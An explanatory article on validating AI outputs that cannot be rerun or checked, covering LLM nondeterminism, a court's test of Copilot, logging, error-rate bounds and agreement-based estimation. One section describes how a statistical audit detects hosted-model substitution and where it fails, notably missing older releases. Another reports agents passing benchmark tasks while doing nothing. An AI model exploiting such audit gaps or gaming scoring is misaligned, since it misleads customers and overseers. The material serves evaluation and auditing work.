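# Validating AI outputs that cannot be reproduced or independently checked in high-stakes use

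## What makes an AI output impossible to reproduce or to check?

An AI output is whatever an AI system returns for an input, such as a mark on a scan, a probability that a borrower will default, a summary of a witness statement, or a mathematical proof. Anyone who plans to act on an output can try to test whether it is right in two ways. They can run the system again to see whether the answer stays the same, or compare the answer with something outside the system.

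The output of ordinary software is easy to reproduce and check. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on AI in policing, point out that a database query follows rules a programmer wrote, returns the same result each time and leaves logic the programmer can trace. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), a trade article, says that for three decades bank staff tested their models on the unwritten assumption that a second run would match the first. That assumption fails for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can give different answers to the same prompt. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this property model stochasticity. Often there is also no answer key to check the answers against.

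### The basic terms

A *reproducible output* is one that the same system gives again, within a stated tolerance, from the same recorded input. For example, a credit model's output is reproducible if the model puts a borrower's chance of default at 3.2% today and at 3.2% next month from the same file. Nobody can reproduce that number if the file wasn't kept or the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model.

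An *independent check* tests an output by a method that does not share the system's sources of error. A biopsy is an independent check on software that marks a breast scan as suspicious, because a flaw in the image that misleads the software does not affect the tissue. A second chatbot is usually a poor check on a first. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that two language models may agree that a text is balanced while a specialist would disagree with both. Informa Connect gives a likely reason: the judging model may have the same weaknesses as the model under test.

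*Ground truth* is the right answer, as far as anyone can establish it, such as whether breast tissue contains cancer. A *reference standard* is whatever people use in its place to score outputs, such as the majority vote of three radiologists. Many documents use the two terms interchangeably. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing the true state of something and lists "ground truth" as a synonym.

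Treating a reference standard's answers as correct does little harm when the standard is nearly perfect. Otherwise, it counts the standard's mistakes as the system's. In 2002 the FBI used DNA tests to re-examine its own microscopic hair comparisons, and 11 percent of the hairs its scientists had matched turned out to come from different people, according to a 2016 report on forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). If a developer had scored a hair-comparison system against those examiners, the system would have been marked wrong each time it correctly answered "different people" on one of the false matches.

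Software engineers call this difficulty the "test oracle problem". Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe it as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. An oracle is whatever the tester consults for the right result. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as fallible, because they can miss a fault or raise an alarm over a program that works.

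*Reliability*, in the measurement sense, is how consistently a method gives the same result. A triage tool that puts the same hundred referrals in the same order on every run is reliable. *Validity* is whether the result is right, or measures what its makers say it measures. The triage tool is valid if the patients at the top of its list are the most urgent ones. A tool that sorted patients by age would be perfectly reliable but mostly invalid as a measure of urgency. Inconsistency does count against validity, because when a question has one right answer, a method that gives five different answers in five runs is wrong at least four times. A plausible explanation doesn't establish validity either. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) treats validity and explainability as separate axes, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

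An *error rate* is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong on a stated kind of case. A face-matching system that declares a match in 1 of 50 comparisons between different people has an error rate of 2% on such comparisons, and may well have a higher rate on siblings. Calculating an error rate requires a definition of a wrong output. For a system that sorts images into categories, the task provides that definition. Relins and Birks argue that free text has no equivalent definition, because an omission can make a summary misleading even when every sentence in it is true. Their claim that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs" holds for a general-purpose model across all its uses, but it is too strong for a single use. In summaries of witness statements, for example, a reviewer can count the invented names and wrong dates, and can also count omissions after deciding which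 facts a summary must contain.

Other fields use some of these words differently. In measurement science, AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* reserves "repeatability" for measurements repeated within a short time by the same operators, with the same procedure and in the same place, and "reproducibility" for measurements by different operators in different places. The credit model's 3.2%, returned again a month later, would fall between the two, under "intermediate precision". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a US report on research practice, uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from a study with new data. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as the ability "to perform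 as required, without failure", which is much more than consistency. A vendor who calls a system reliable may therefore mean that it gives consistent outputs or that it performs as required without failure.

### Reproducing and checking are separate

An output can pass one of the two tests and fail the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Someone can check it independently | Nobody can check it independently |
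|---|---|---|
| **The system gives it again** | A logged calculation of a loan instalment | A fixed risk score for an event that staff then prevented |
| **The system does not give it again** | A chatbot's arithmetic | An unlogged judgement about a person's intent |

A loan instalment is easy to reproduce and to check, because the bank can rerun the formula and the customer can work out the figure by hand. A chatbot asked to multiply 17 by 24 might answer 408 in one run and 398 in the next. This inconsistency hardly matters, because a calculator shows that 408 is correct.

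A risk score can be reproducible but impossible to check. Suppose a hospital runs a "locked" model, the FDA's term for one that returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, and the model puts a patient's risk of cardiac arrest tonight at 70%. The staff move the patient to intensive care, and no arrest follows. Rerunning the model on the same input would give 70% again, but nobody can tell whether the patient was ever in danger, because an uneventful night is what one would expect whether the alarm was false or intensive care prevented an arrest.

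Some outputs can be neither reproduced nor checked. For example, a police officer might ask a chatbot whether a message was a threat or a joke, act on the answer, and save neither the prompt nor the model version. Nobody can then rerun the query, and nobody can inspect what the sender meant at the time. Keeping a log would have taken almost no effort and made a rerun possible, but it would not have revealed the sender's intent.

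### Four obstacles to checking

Some AI outputs cannot be checked when they are produced because the outcome is not yet known. If a model forecasts that a borrower will default within five years, the bank will know in five years whether the forecast was right, but that is too late for the lending decision. Waiting also doesn't help if the forecast changes what happens, since a bank that refuses the loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

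Once a lender refuses a borrower, nobody can ever know whether that borrower would have repaid the loan. Nor can anyone know how a patient who took one drug would have fared on a different one. More time, money or disclosure would not help. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to the two drugs by chance, estimates the average difference between the groups, but it cannot show how a particular patient would have fared on the other drug.

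A third obstacle is closed access, where the truth or the material that would reveal it exists or once existed, but the person who needs it cannot get it. For example, a vendor may keep its training data as a trade secret, or a laboratory may have used up the only blood sample in the first test. Disclosure would solve the first problem, but the sample cannot be recovered. The National Academies list proprietary data and code among the difficulties for reproducibility in science, and Informa Connect describes the same difficulty for banks that rent a large model from a provider. The provider keeps the training data and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so the bank has to judge the model from inputs and outputs and accept more residual risk than with its own model. Such secrecy prevents inspection of the system and often an exact rerun, but checking the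 output can still be possible, as when someone uses a calculator to check a chatbot's arithmetic.

Finally, an output may be fully open to inspection when nobody has the skill or time to judge it. In a proof of several thousand pages, every step is visible to a reader able to follow it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* says that paid crowds label simple images well but, without specialist knowledge, cannot reliably judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Hiring specialists helps if they are available, and taking more time helps if the decision can wait. Neither helps much when outputs arrive faster than people can check them. If a system can write such a proof in an afternoon and a referee needs a year to read it, adding referees will only slow the growth of the backlog.

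An output that nobody has checked may still be checkable. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that deploy the same diagnostic system. One can defend its decision with high confidence because it holds evidence that others can trace and verify. The other lacks such evidence and cannot, even if its system is just as accurate. The example rightly places the fault in missing records, which the second hospital could have kept. The paper also proposes a score for the strength of evidence, but only as a concept, without prescribing how to measure it.

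When an organisation says an output cannot be checked, it is fair to ask what prevents the check. Some obstacles disappear with time. A forecast made in 2021 about 2024 could not be checked when it was made, but the year it covers is now over. Neglect can also make a check permanently impossible, as when a laboratory uses up a whole sample unnecessarily or an officer closes a chat window without saving the conversation.

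### What high stakes change

The stakes are high when an error does serious, sometimes irreparable harm to people who did not choose the tool, such as hospital patients or police suspects. Problems with reproducing or checking an output matter little when a chatbot recommends a film. Relins and Birks note that policing decisions bear on safety and liberty, and that automation can make a single flaw affect many people at once.

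Forensic science shows the harm that can result, although the errors there came from human examiners. PCAST counted 342 defendants who had been exonerated as a result of DNA testing in past cases. Independent reviews found that many of those convictions rested partly on testimony from experts who wrongly told juries that similarities between hairs, bullets or bite marks implicated the defendant with high certainty. DNA testing provided an independent check, but only after conviction and only where biological material had been kept.

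High stakes also make checking harder. Clinicians try to prevent a predicted cardiac arrest rather than wait to see whether it happens, so the most serious warnings are often the ones that can't be verified. When an error is irreversible, evidence that arrives afterwards can help only other people. *The AI Evaluability Gap* therefore requires more confidence in systems on which human safety depends than in a minor software feature.

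Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, wants anyone who relies on AI for a consequential decision to ask where it fails, who bears its errors, who can override it, and what means of appeal and correction exist, as well as how accurate it is. He argues that even a sensor that falls short of laboratory accuracy can change how farmers work if they would otherwise measure nothing and they treat its reading as an estimate. A clinic without a specialist could make a similar argument, but it would be accepting a risk on behalf of its patients, whereas the farmer risks his own crop.

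### Method, application and output

People who ask whether an AI output is "valid" often conflate three questions: whether the method is good, whether someone applied it properly, and whether this output is right. PCAST separates the first two for forensic evidence. A method has "foundational validity" if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. "Validity as applied" requires that the examiner has been shown capable of using the method reliably and did so in the case. Others can judge whether the examiner did so only if they see the procedures, results and laboratory notes.

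A sound method can still be applied wrongly. PCAST found that DNA analysis of a sample from one person is sound at every step, with a tiny chance that samples from two different people share a profile. Human error is much more likely, and a laboratory that mixes up two tubes gets a false result.

A properly applied method can still give a wrong output. If a method wrongly declares a match in 1 of 50 comparisons between different people, careful examiners who follow every step will still produce false matches at about that rate. PCAST therefore wants examiners to explain in each case that two samples can meet a method's criteria for a match without coming from the same source. An unreliable method can also give a right output by luck. Studies in 2009 and 2010 found that bite-mark procedures could not reliably include or exclude a suspect, but an examiner who uses them may still name the right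 person.

For an AI system that marks breast scans, the method, its application and each individual mark need different evidence. Trials on many patients provide evidence about the method. The hospital's log provides evidence about the application, since it can show whether the software read the right patient's scan and whether the hospital ran the version tested in the trials. A biopsy provides evidence about the particular mark. In the definition that NIST adopts, validation confirms that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, which does not establish that it handled a particular scan correctly. Where nobody can do a biopsy or a similar check, the only evidence is the trials and the log, which can show how often marks of this kind are right but not whether this one is wrong.

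## What does it prove to run the same question again?

In October 2024 a judge in Saratoga County, New York, tested a chatbot's arithmetic by asking it the same question on three computers. The case concerned a trust that had kept a house in the Bahamas until 2022. The beneficiary argued that the trustee, his aunt, should have sold the house long before and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, calculated what the delay had cost him. The judge's decision, *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), records that Ranson cross-checked his figures with the chatbot, Microsoft Copilot. Ranson could not recall what he had typed, name Copilot's sources or explain how it arrives at an answer.

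Schopf asked Copilot on three computers what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund on December 31, 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000, a spread of about 0.3%. Schopf conceded the differences were not large, but thought any variation called Copilot's reliability and accuracy into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, where a New York court decides whether a method is generally accepted in its field. New York's highest court had accepted DNA-analysis software in *People v. Wakefield*, but only after a hearing at which experts explained the formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. Nobody had offered similar evidence for Copilot. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures on other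 grounds, such as a start date more than three years too early.

A spreadsheet could have settled the sum. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that an expert who uses Excel would probably have to hand over the file so that the other side can check the assumptions and the numbers. In this case the spreadsheet needs one line per year. Compounding $250,000 at the fund's yearly returns for 2005 to 2020, as listed by Total Real Returns (2026), gives about $833,000. Over the first ten years, the same returns turn $10,000 into $19,579, which is within $11 of the figure in the fund's annual report, Vanguard (2014). The same $250,000 in the fund's cheaper Admiral Shares, whose returns Vanguard also publishes, would have reached about $849,000.

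Copilot's three answers are therefore about 14% too high for the date in the court's question, unless the fund gained 14% in January 2021 alone. It gained about that much in the whole of 2021, and adding the full year's gain gives roughly $950,400. Either Copilot calculated to the wrong date or the printed decision misquotes the prompt. If the prompt is printed correctly, the court noticed that the three answers differed by up to 0.3% but missed that all three were badly wrong.

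### Why the answer changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws a token at random. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

probability of a token = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

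If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature T = 1, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, a user can make the random draws repeat by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

Runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

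The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the random order in which a graphics chip's cores finish their work is mostly not the cause in language models, although many engineers blame it, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

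A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. This alters the last digits of the tokens' scores, so when two tokens are nearly tied, which one scores higher can change. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips also affect the output, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

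Engineers can remove this source of variation by writing kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts were identical, but they run more slowly. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved version, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own deterministic mode. Setting a seed is not enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it fixes only the random draws and doesn't affect the arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of queries to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, where the outputs still diverged occasionally at a small number of token positions.

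Two other causes lie outside the arithmetic. Many chatbots search the web or call other software before they answer, and the results become part of the model's input. If a user types the same question about a fund on Monday and on Friday, the model may receive a different version of a web page each time.

The model may also have changed. A customer of a hosted service requests a model by name, but the provider decides what runs under that name and can update the model without notice or withdraw it. What runs under one name can also differ between providers. *API-TAIL* (October 2026), an audit by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) where various providers serve two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Of 36 endpoints that it classified, 10 ran heavily compressed versions of the model, inserted their own instructions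 ahead of the customer's, or ignored the temperature the customer had requested.

### What to record

A rerun needs everything that can alter the output, which is a good deal more than the question.

| What to keep | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The full input: the prompt, earlier messages, attached files and any standing instructions from the provider | A single added instruction can change the answer |
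| Search results and the output of other tools, saved as the model received them | The same search may return something else tomorrow |
| The exact model version and its numerical precision | One name can cover several versions, and compression changes the scores |
| Temperature, seed, length limit, cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, and penalties on repeated words | These settings govern which token the software picks |
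| The serving software, the type and number of chips, and whether the kernels allow for batch size | These determine the order of the sums |
| Every output, with the date and time | Without the original there is nothing to compare |

Ranson could not supply even the first item. A more careful user of a hosted chatbot could save the prompt, the date and the answer, but would usually have to ask the provider for the rest. *API-TAIL* notes that providers rarely document the temperature, cut-offs, penalties and standing instructions they use. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can record every item in the table and keep a copy of the weights, so it can repeat a run years later.

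The word "every" in the last row is important in litigation because an expert can ask a chatbot 20 times, submit the most helpful answer, and keep a perfect record of that one run. The record will mislead anyone who doesn't know about the other 19.

### Checking which model wrote a text

A hospital that has tested one version of a model has good reason to check whether its provider is really running that version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the published weights. *DiFR* (2025) cites tests in which some vendors of another open model, Kimi K2, matched a reference version only 61–72% on a rough measure of how the model called other software. Neither result proves fraud, since compression or a faulty installation could produce the same mismatch.

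The most direct check is to recompute the text. An auditor feeds the recorded input to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings, and sees whether the same tokens come out. *DiFR* develops a version of this check that tolerates the small numerical differences described above. An auditor can test a random sample of outputs, because a systematic fault will show up in the sample. The auditor needs a copy of the model, which customers of a closed service don't have.

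Other methods work from the statistics of many replies. *One Token Is Enough* uses the distribution of a model's one-token answers as a kind of fingerprint. *API-TAIL* has the auditor send a batch of prompts, typically 200, and use a local copy of the advertised model to work out how improbable each reply is under that model. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each token, take minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. This is the token's surprisal.
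2. Add up the surprisals in a reply, subtract the total that the model's own writing would have on average, and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, is close to zero for a reply typical of the model.
3. Choose the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to almost nothing. This absorbs the effect of an honest provider's settings, which shift all the replies together.
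4. Count the replies whose z is still above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The company tested the method by mixing real replies from other models into simulated audits. On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a different model supplied a tenth of the replies, the audit caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One older release of Qwen, taken from the developer's own platform and queried as an ordinary user would query it, was much harder to detect. The audit never caught it when it supplied a tenth of the replies, and caught it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter. This is a serious gap because a customer who suspects a rollback would be looking for an older release. A statistical audit also needs a batch of replies, so it cannot authenticate a single paragraph in a court file.

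Without a copy of the model, there are even fewer options. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), some audits require access to the model's internal workings, and others rely on the provider to report accurately which model it ran.

Even a perfect audit would not show whether the text is true. A low z score means that a reply is typical of the model, so if the model typically gets a fact wrong, the wrong answer will also score low. If an audit had proved that a particular version of Copilot produced the $949,070.97 figure, the figure would still have been about $116,000 above $833,000.

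### From agreement to correctness

Running the same question again shows how consistently a system answers, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question 100 times and gives the same wrong answer 95 times. From these runs, we could infer that it would give that answer in roughly 89% to 98% of further runs, and the range would be the same if the answer were right. Running the question 10,000 times would only narrow the range.

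A majority vote makes things worse. A single run is wrong 95% of the time, but the majority of three runs is wrong 99.3% of the time. Voting helps when the right answer is the most likely one and the errors scatter around it, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether this is the case. Reruns of one model share its weights, its training data and the prompt, so they are not an independent check on each other.

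Agreement between runs can also be an artefact of the settings. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, then at temperature zero, with arithmetic that never varies, the software will print "yes" every time. Making a system deterministic is useful for audits, but it removes the variation between answers that would show how uncertain the model was.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat their mistakes. They asked nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 more answers whenever the first was wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that holds elsewhere, rerunning a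 question will miss a larger share of a better model's mistakes. However, these models are now old, and answering short factual questions is very different from working with a medical file.

Tan and colleagues also tried to detect errors from disagreement among the samples. They scored detection by the chance that a wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models, disagreement scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second result is almost true by definition, since self-consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. It still matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of confidence, because disagreement is a poor way to detect these errors.

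Some evidence suggests that consistency and error can even go together. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on known medical mistakes, across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to the mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a particular concept did not predict where it would go wrong. The evidence for the relationship between models also weakens once the analysis accounts for results from the same model being related, with the p-value rising from under one in a million to 0.036. This is not enough reason for a hospital to choose the less consistent of two models, but it also has no grounds for treating consistency as a sign of accuracy.

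### When variation matters

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement because it sets an upper limit on accuracy. If 60 of 100 runs give one diagnosis, 30 a second and 10 a third, and only one diagnosis can be right, at most 60 runs are correct. Disagreement can also make a decision arbitrary. For example, two applicants with identical files might get different credit scores because one applied at a busy time of day. This is objectionable even if nobody can say which score is better.

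A failed rerun proves less about the person who reports an output. In the Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared in only 7.8% of the runs, so anyone who saved one of the 80 texts and reran the prompt would probably have got a different one. A lawyer who reruns a witness's prompt and gets different wording hasn't shown that the witness made the answer up.

Much variation is harmless. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and comparing their meaning would count them as agreeing, although comparing them character by character would not. Whether a difference between numbers matters depends on how they will be used. A difference of $2,800 in an estimate of about $950,000 might not change how a court decides a claim for damages. But if a bank refuses loans to anyone whose risk of default is above 5%, and a borrower comes out at 4.9% in one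 run and 5.1% in the next, a difference of 0.2 percentage points decides whether that person gets the loan. Before looking at the results, the bank should therefore decide how much variation it will tolerate, and it should send borrowers that close to the limit to a human underwriter.

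## How can an error rate be measured without knowing the right answers?

Evaluators normally measure an error rate by scoring outputs against an answer key, which rerunning the system cannot provide. A hospital or bank without a key for its live outputs can still test its system on cases that someone has already solved, wait for events to show whether the live outputs were right, ask a panel of experts, or estimate the error rate from how often several judges agree.

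### Test cases with known answers

The most direct method is to hide solved cases among the real ones. A hospital could mix old scans with known biopsy results into today's queue and count the software's errors on them. Companies that pay crowds to label data also use hidden items to find careless workers. Hiding the cases matters because staff may take more care over a case they know is a test, and a vendor who knows the test cases can tune the software to them.

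Suppose the software makes no errors on n test cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, because a system that errs 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without an error only 4.9% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this formula, 3 divided by the number of cases, to Hanley and recommend it for samples above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their keyhole operations. By this formula, a surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can claim only that the risk of death is below 5%.

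Showing that an error rate is low takes many cases. Supporting "below 0.1%" requires 3,000 cases without an error, which is a problem if each needs a biopsy result. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further error, to support "below 1%".

The cases also have to be independent. If a tester asks ten questions about each of 30 patient files, and the software tends to misread whole files, the sample counts as closer to 30 cases than 300, and the bound is nearer 10%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that the unit to count for a chatbot may be a whole task with several exchanges. In that case, a test of 300 single questions is weak evidence about long conversations.

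A record with no errors is only as reliable as the scoring behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see the statement "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One fault the review documents is that agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks.

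Even with perfect scoring, the bound applies only to the system and the kind of cases tested. Cases with known answers are often the easier ones. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and a fifth of live cases are hard. Its live error rate is about 4%, but it has a 74% chance of making no errors on 300 easy test cases, a result that would seem to support an error rate below 1%.

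Leaked answers have a similar effect. If the test cases and their solutions were in the model's training data, the model may have memorised them, in which case its score will overstate its accuracy on new cases. Cases that arose after training ended avoid this problem, as long as the tester keeps them private.

The model may also change after the test. Informa Connect tells banks to test again when the provider changes the version, when anyone edits the prompt or the source documents, when a new kind of input appears, or when a system approved for drafting starts to inform decisions. If the provider doesn't announce a new version, running a small set of hidden cases every week would detect a large change, but detecting a small one would take many weeks.

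Finally, the live users may differ from the test users. Caban reports that Seshadri and colleagues tested customer-service agents with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and with language models that played the customer. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had consistently lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English. An average over all users would hide that difference, so a tester who wants to claim an error rate below 1% for each group needs about 300 error-free cases from each.

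### Waiting for the outcome

A bank that logged its five-year default forecasts in 2021 can score them in 2026, but the error rate will be for the 2021 model, which the bank may have replaced by then.

A more serious problem arises when people act on the output. Suppose a cardiac-arrest alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would have had an arrest without help, and the staff prevent 40 of those arrests. The records will show 20 arrests, so 80 of the 100 alarms will look false when only 40 were, and the alarm will look worse the more arrests the staff prevent. The bias can also go the other way. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, some will die because of the prediction, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

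People often learn the right answer for only some cases. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, notes that doctors usually apply the confirming procedure only to patients with at least one positive test. Suppose software reads scans from 1,000 patients, ten of whom have cancer, and flags eight of those ten along with 40 healthy patients. Biopsies of the 48 flagged patients show that a sixth of the flags are right. The other 952 patients don't get biopsies, so the two missed cancers go uncounted and the software seems to have missed none.

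One remedy is to run the system for a while and log its outputs without showing them to anyone, so that they can't affect what happens. This works before a hospital adopts an alarm, but withholding warnings is hard to justify once the staff believe the alarm works. A bank can instead lend to a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. It will lose money on some of them, but it will learn how many repay. A hospital can give a random sample of unflagged patients a thorough second examination. If 500 such examinations find no cancer, the 3/n rule puts the share of unflagged patients with a missed cancer below 0.6%.

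### A panel in place of the truth

If neither an old case nor a later event can supply the answer, testers usually use experts' verdicts as the reference standard, but those verdicts also contain errors. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming one observer, such as a senior clinician, is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

The bias can be large for a good system. Take a yes-or-no task on which the system is right 98% of the time and the panel 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

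0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%

The system therefore appears to be wrong on 6.8% of cases when it is actually wrong on 2%. But if its developer had trained it on the same panel's labels and it had learned to copy them exactly, it would appear to make no errors while being wrong on 5% of cases. The true error rate can be lower or higher than the measured one, depending on how often the system and the panel make the same mistakes.

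Testers can improve the panel by adding experts. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. The experts should answer before they see the system's output, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence, would otherwise pull their answers towards it. Even then, the test measures how often the system disagrees with the panel, and a vendor who calls that an error rate is assuming that the panel is right.

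### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Statisticians can also estimate the error rates of several judges, meaning people or programs that each answer every item, without treating any of them as correct. They use latent class models, which treat the true answer as a hidden (latent) category to be inferred.

The simplest version has three judges who answer yes-or-no items. Assume that each judge is as accurate on items whose true answer is "yes" as on those whose true answer is "no", and that their errors are independent. If judge 1 is right with probability p₁ and judge 2 with probability p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

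agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

a₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 86% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 77%, and judges 2 and 3 on 74%. Then a₁₂ = 0.72, a₁₃ = 0.54 and a₂₃ = 0.48. Multiplying the two values that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other judges:

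(2p₁ − 1)² = a₁₂ × a₁₃ ÷ a₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81

So 2p₁ − 1 = 0.9 and p₁ = 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for judge 2 and 80% for judge 3, without an answer key. The square root could also be −0.9, which would make the judges right 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the user has to assume that the judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies such a model to language models, makes this assumption by following the majority vote.

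The estimate also needs many items. With only 100, chance could easily lower the last agreement rate from 74% to 70%, which would raise judge 1's estimated accuracy from 95% to 99.3%.

Real judges are rarely equally good on both kinds of item. A cautious doctor may catch nearly every case of a disease but also suspect it in many healthy people. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allow for this, and for questions with more than two answers. Their problem was patient records in which the true response was unavailable. The method works as follows:

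1. Make a first guess at the true answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each judge gives each answer when the truth is "yes", and when it is "no".
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer, with more weight on the better judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, use only two tests, but doctors must give both to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. There are six unknowns: each test has one error rate for sick people and another for healthy people, and each population has its own rate of disease. In each population the results fall into four groups (both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement). Their shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three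 independent numbers. The resulting six numbers are enough to find the six unknowns if the tests' error rates are the same in both populations. If the disease is equally common in both, the second population adds no new information.

All these methods assume that, among items with the same true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose the three judges in the example all get a tenth of the items wrong, perhaps because those items contain a trap that fools all of them, and behave as before on the rest. They agree on every one of those items, so the first agreement rate becomes 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 = 0.874, and the others rise to 0.793 and 0.766.

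| | Estimated accuracy without the trap | Estimated accuracy with it | True accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 95% | 95.4% | 85.5% |
| Judge 2 | 90% | 91.2% | 81% |
| Judge 3 | 80% | 82.3% | 72% |

Each judge's accuracy has fallen by 8 to 9.5 percentage points, but every estimate has gone up. In the extreme case, three copies of a system that always answers a given question the same way agree every time, so the formula gives their accuracy as 100% whatever it really is.

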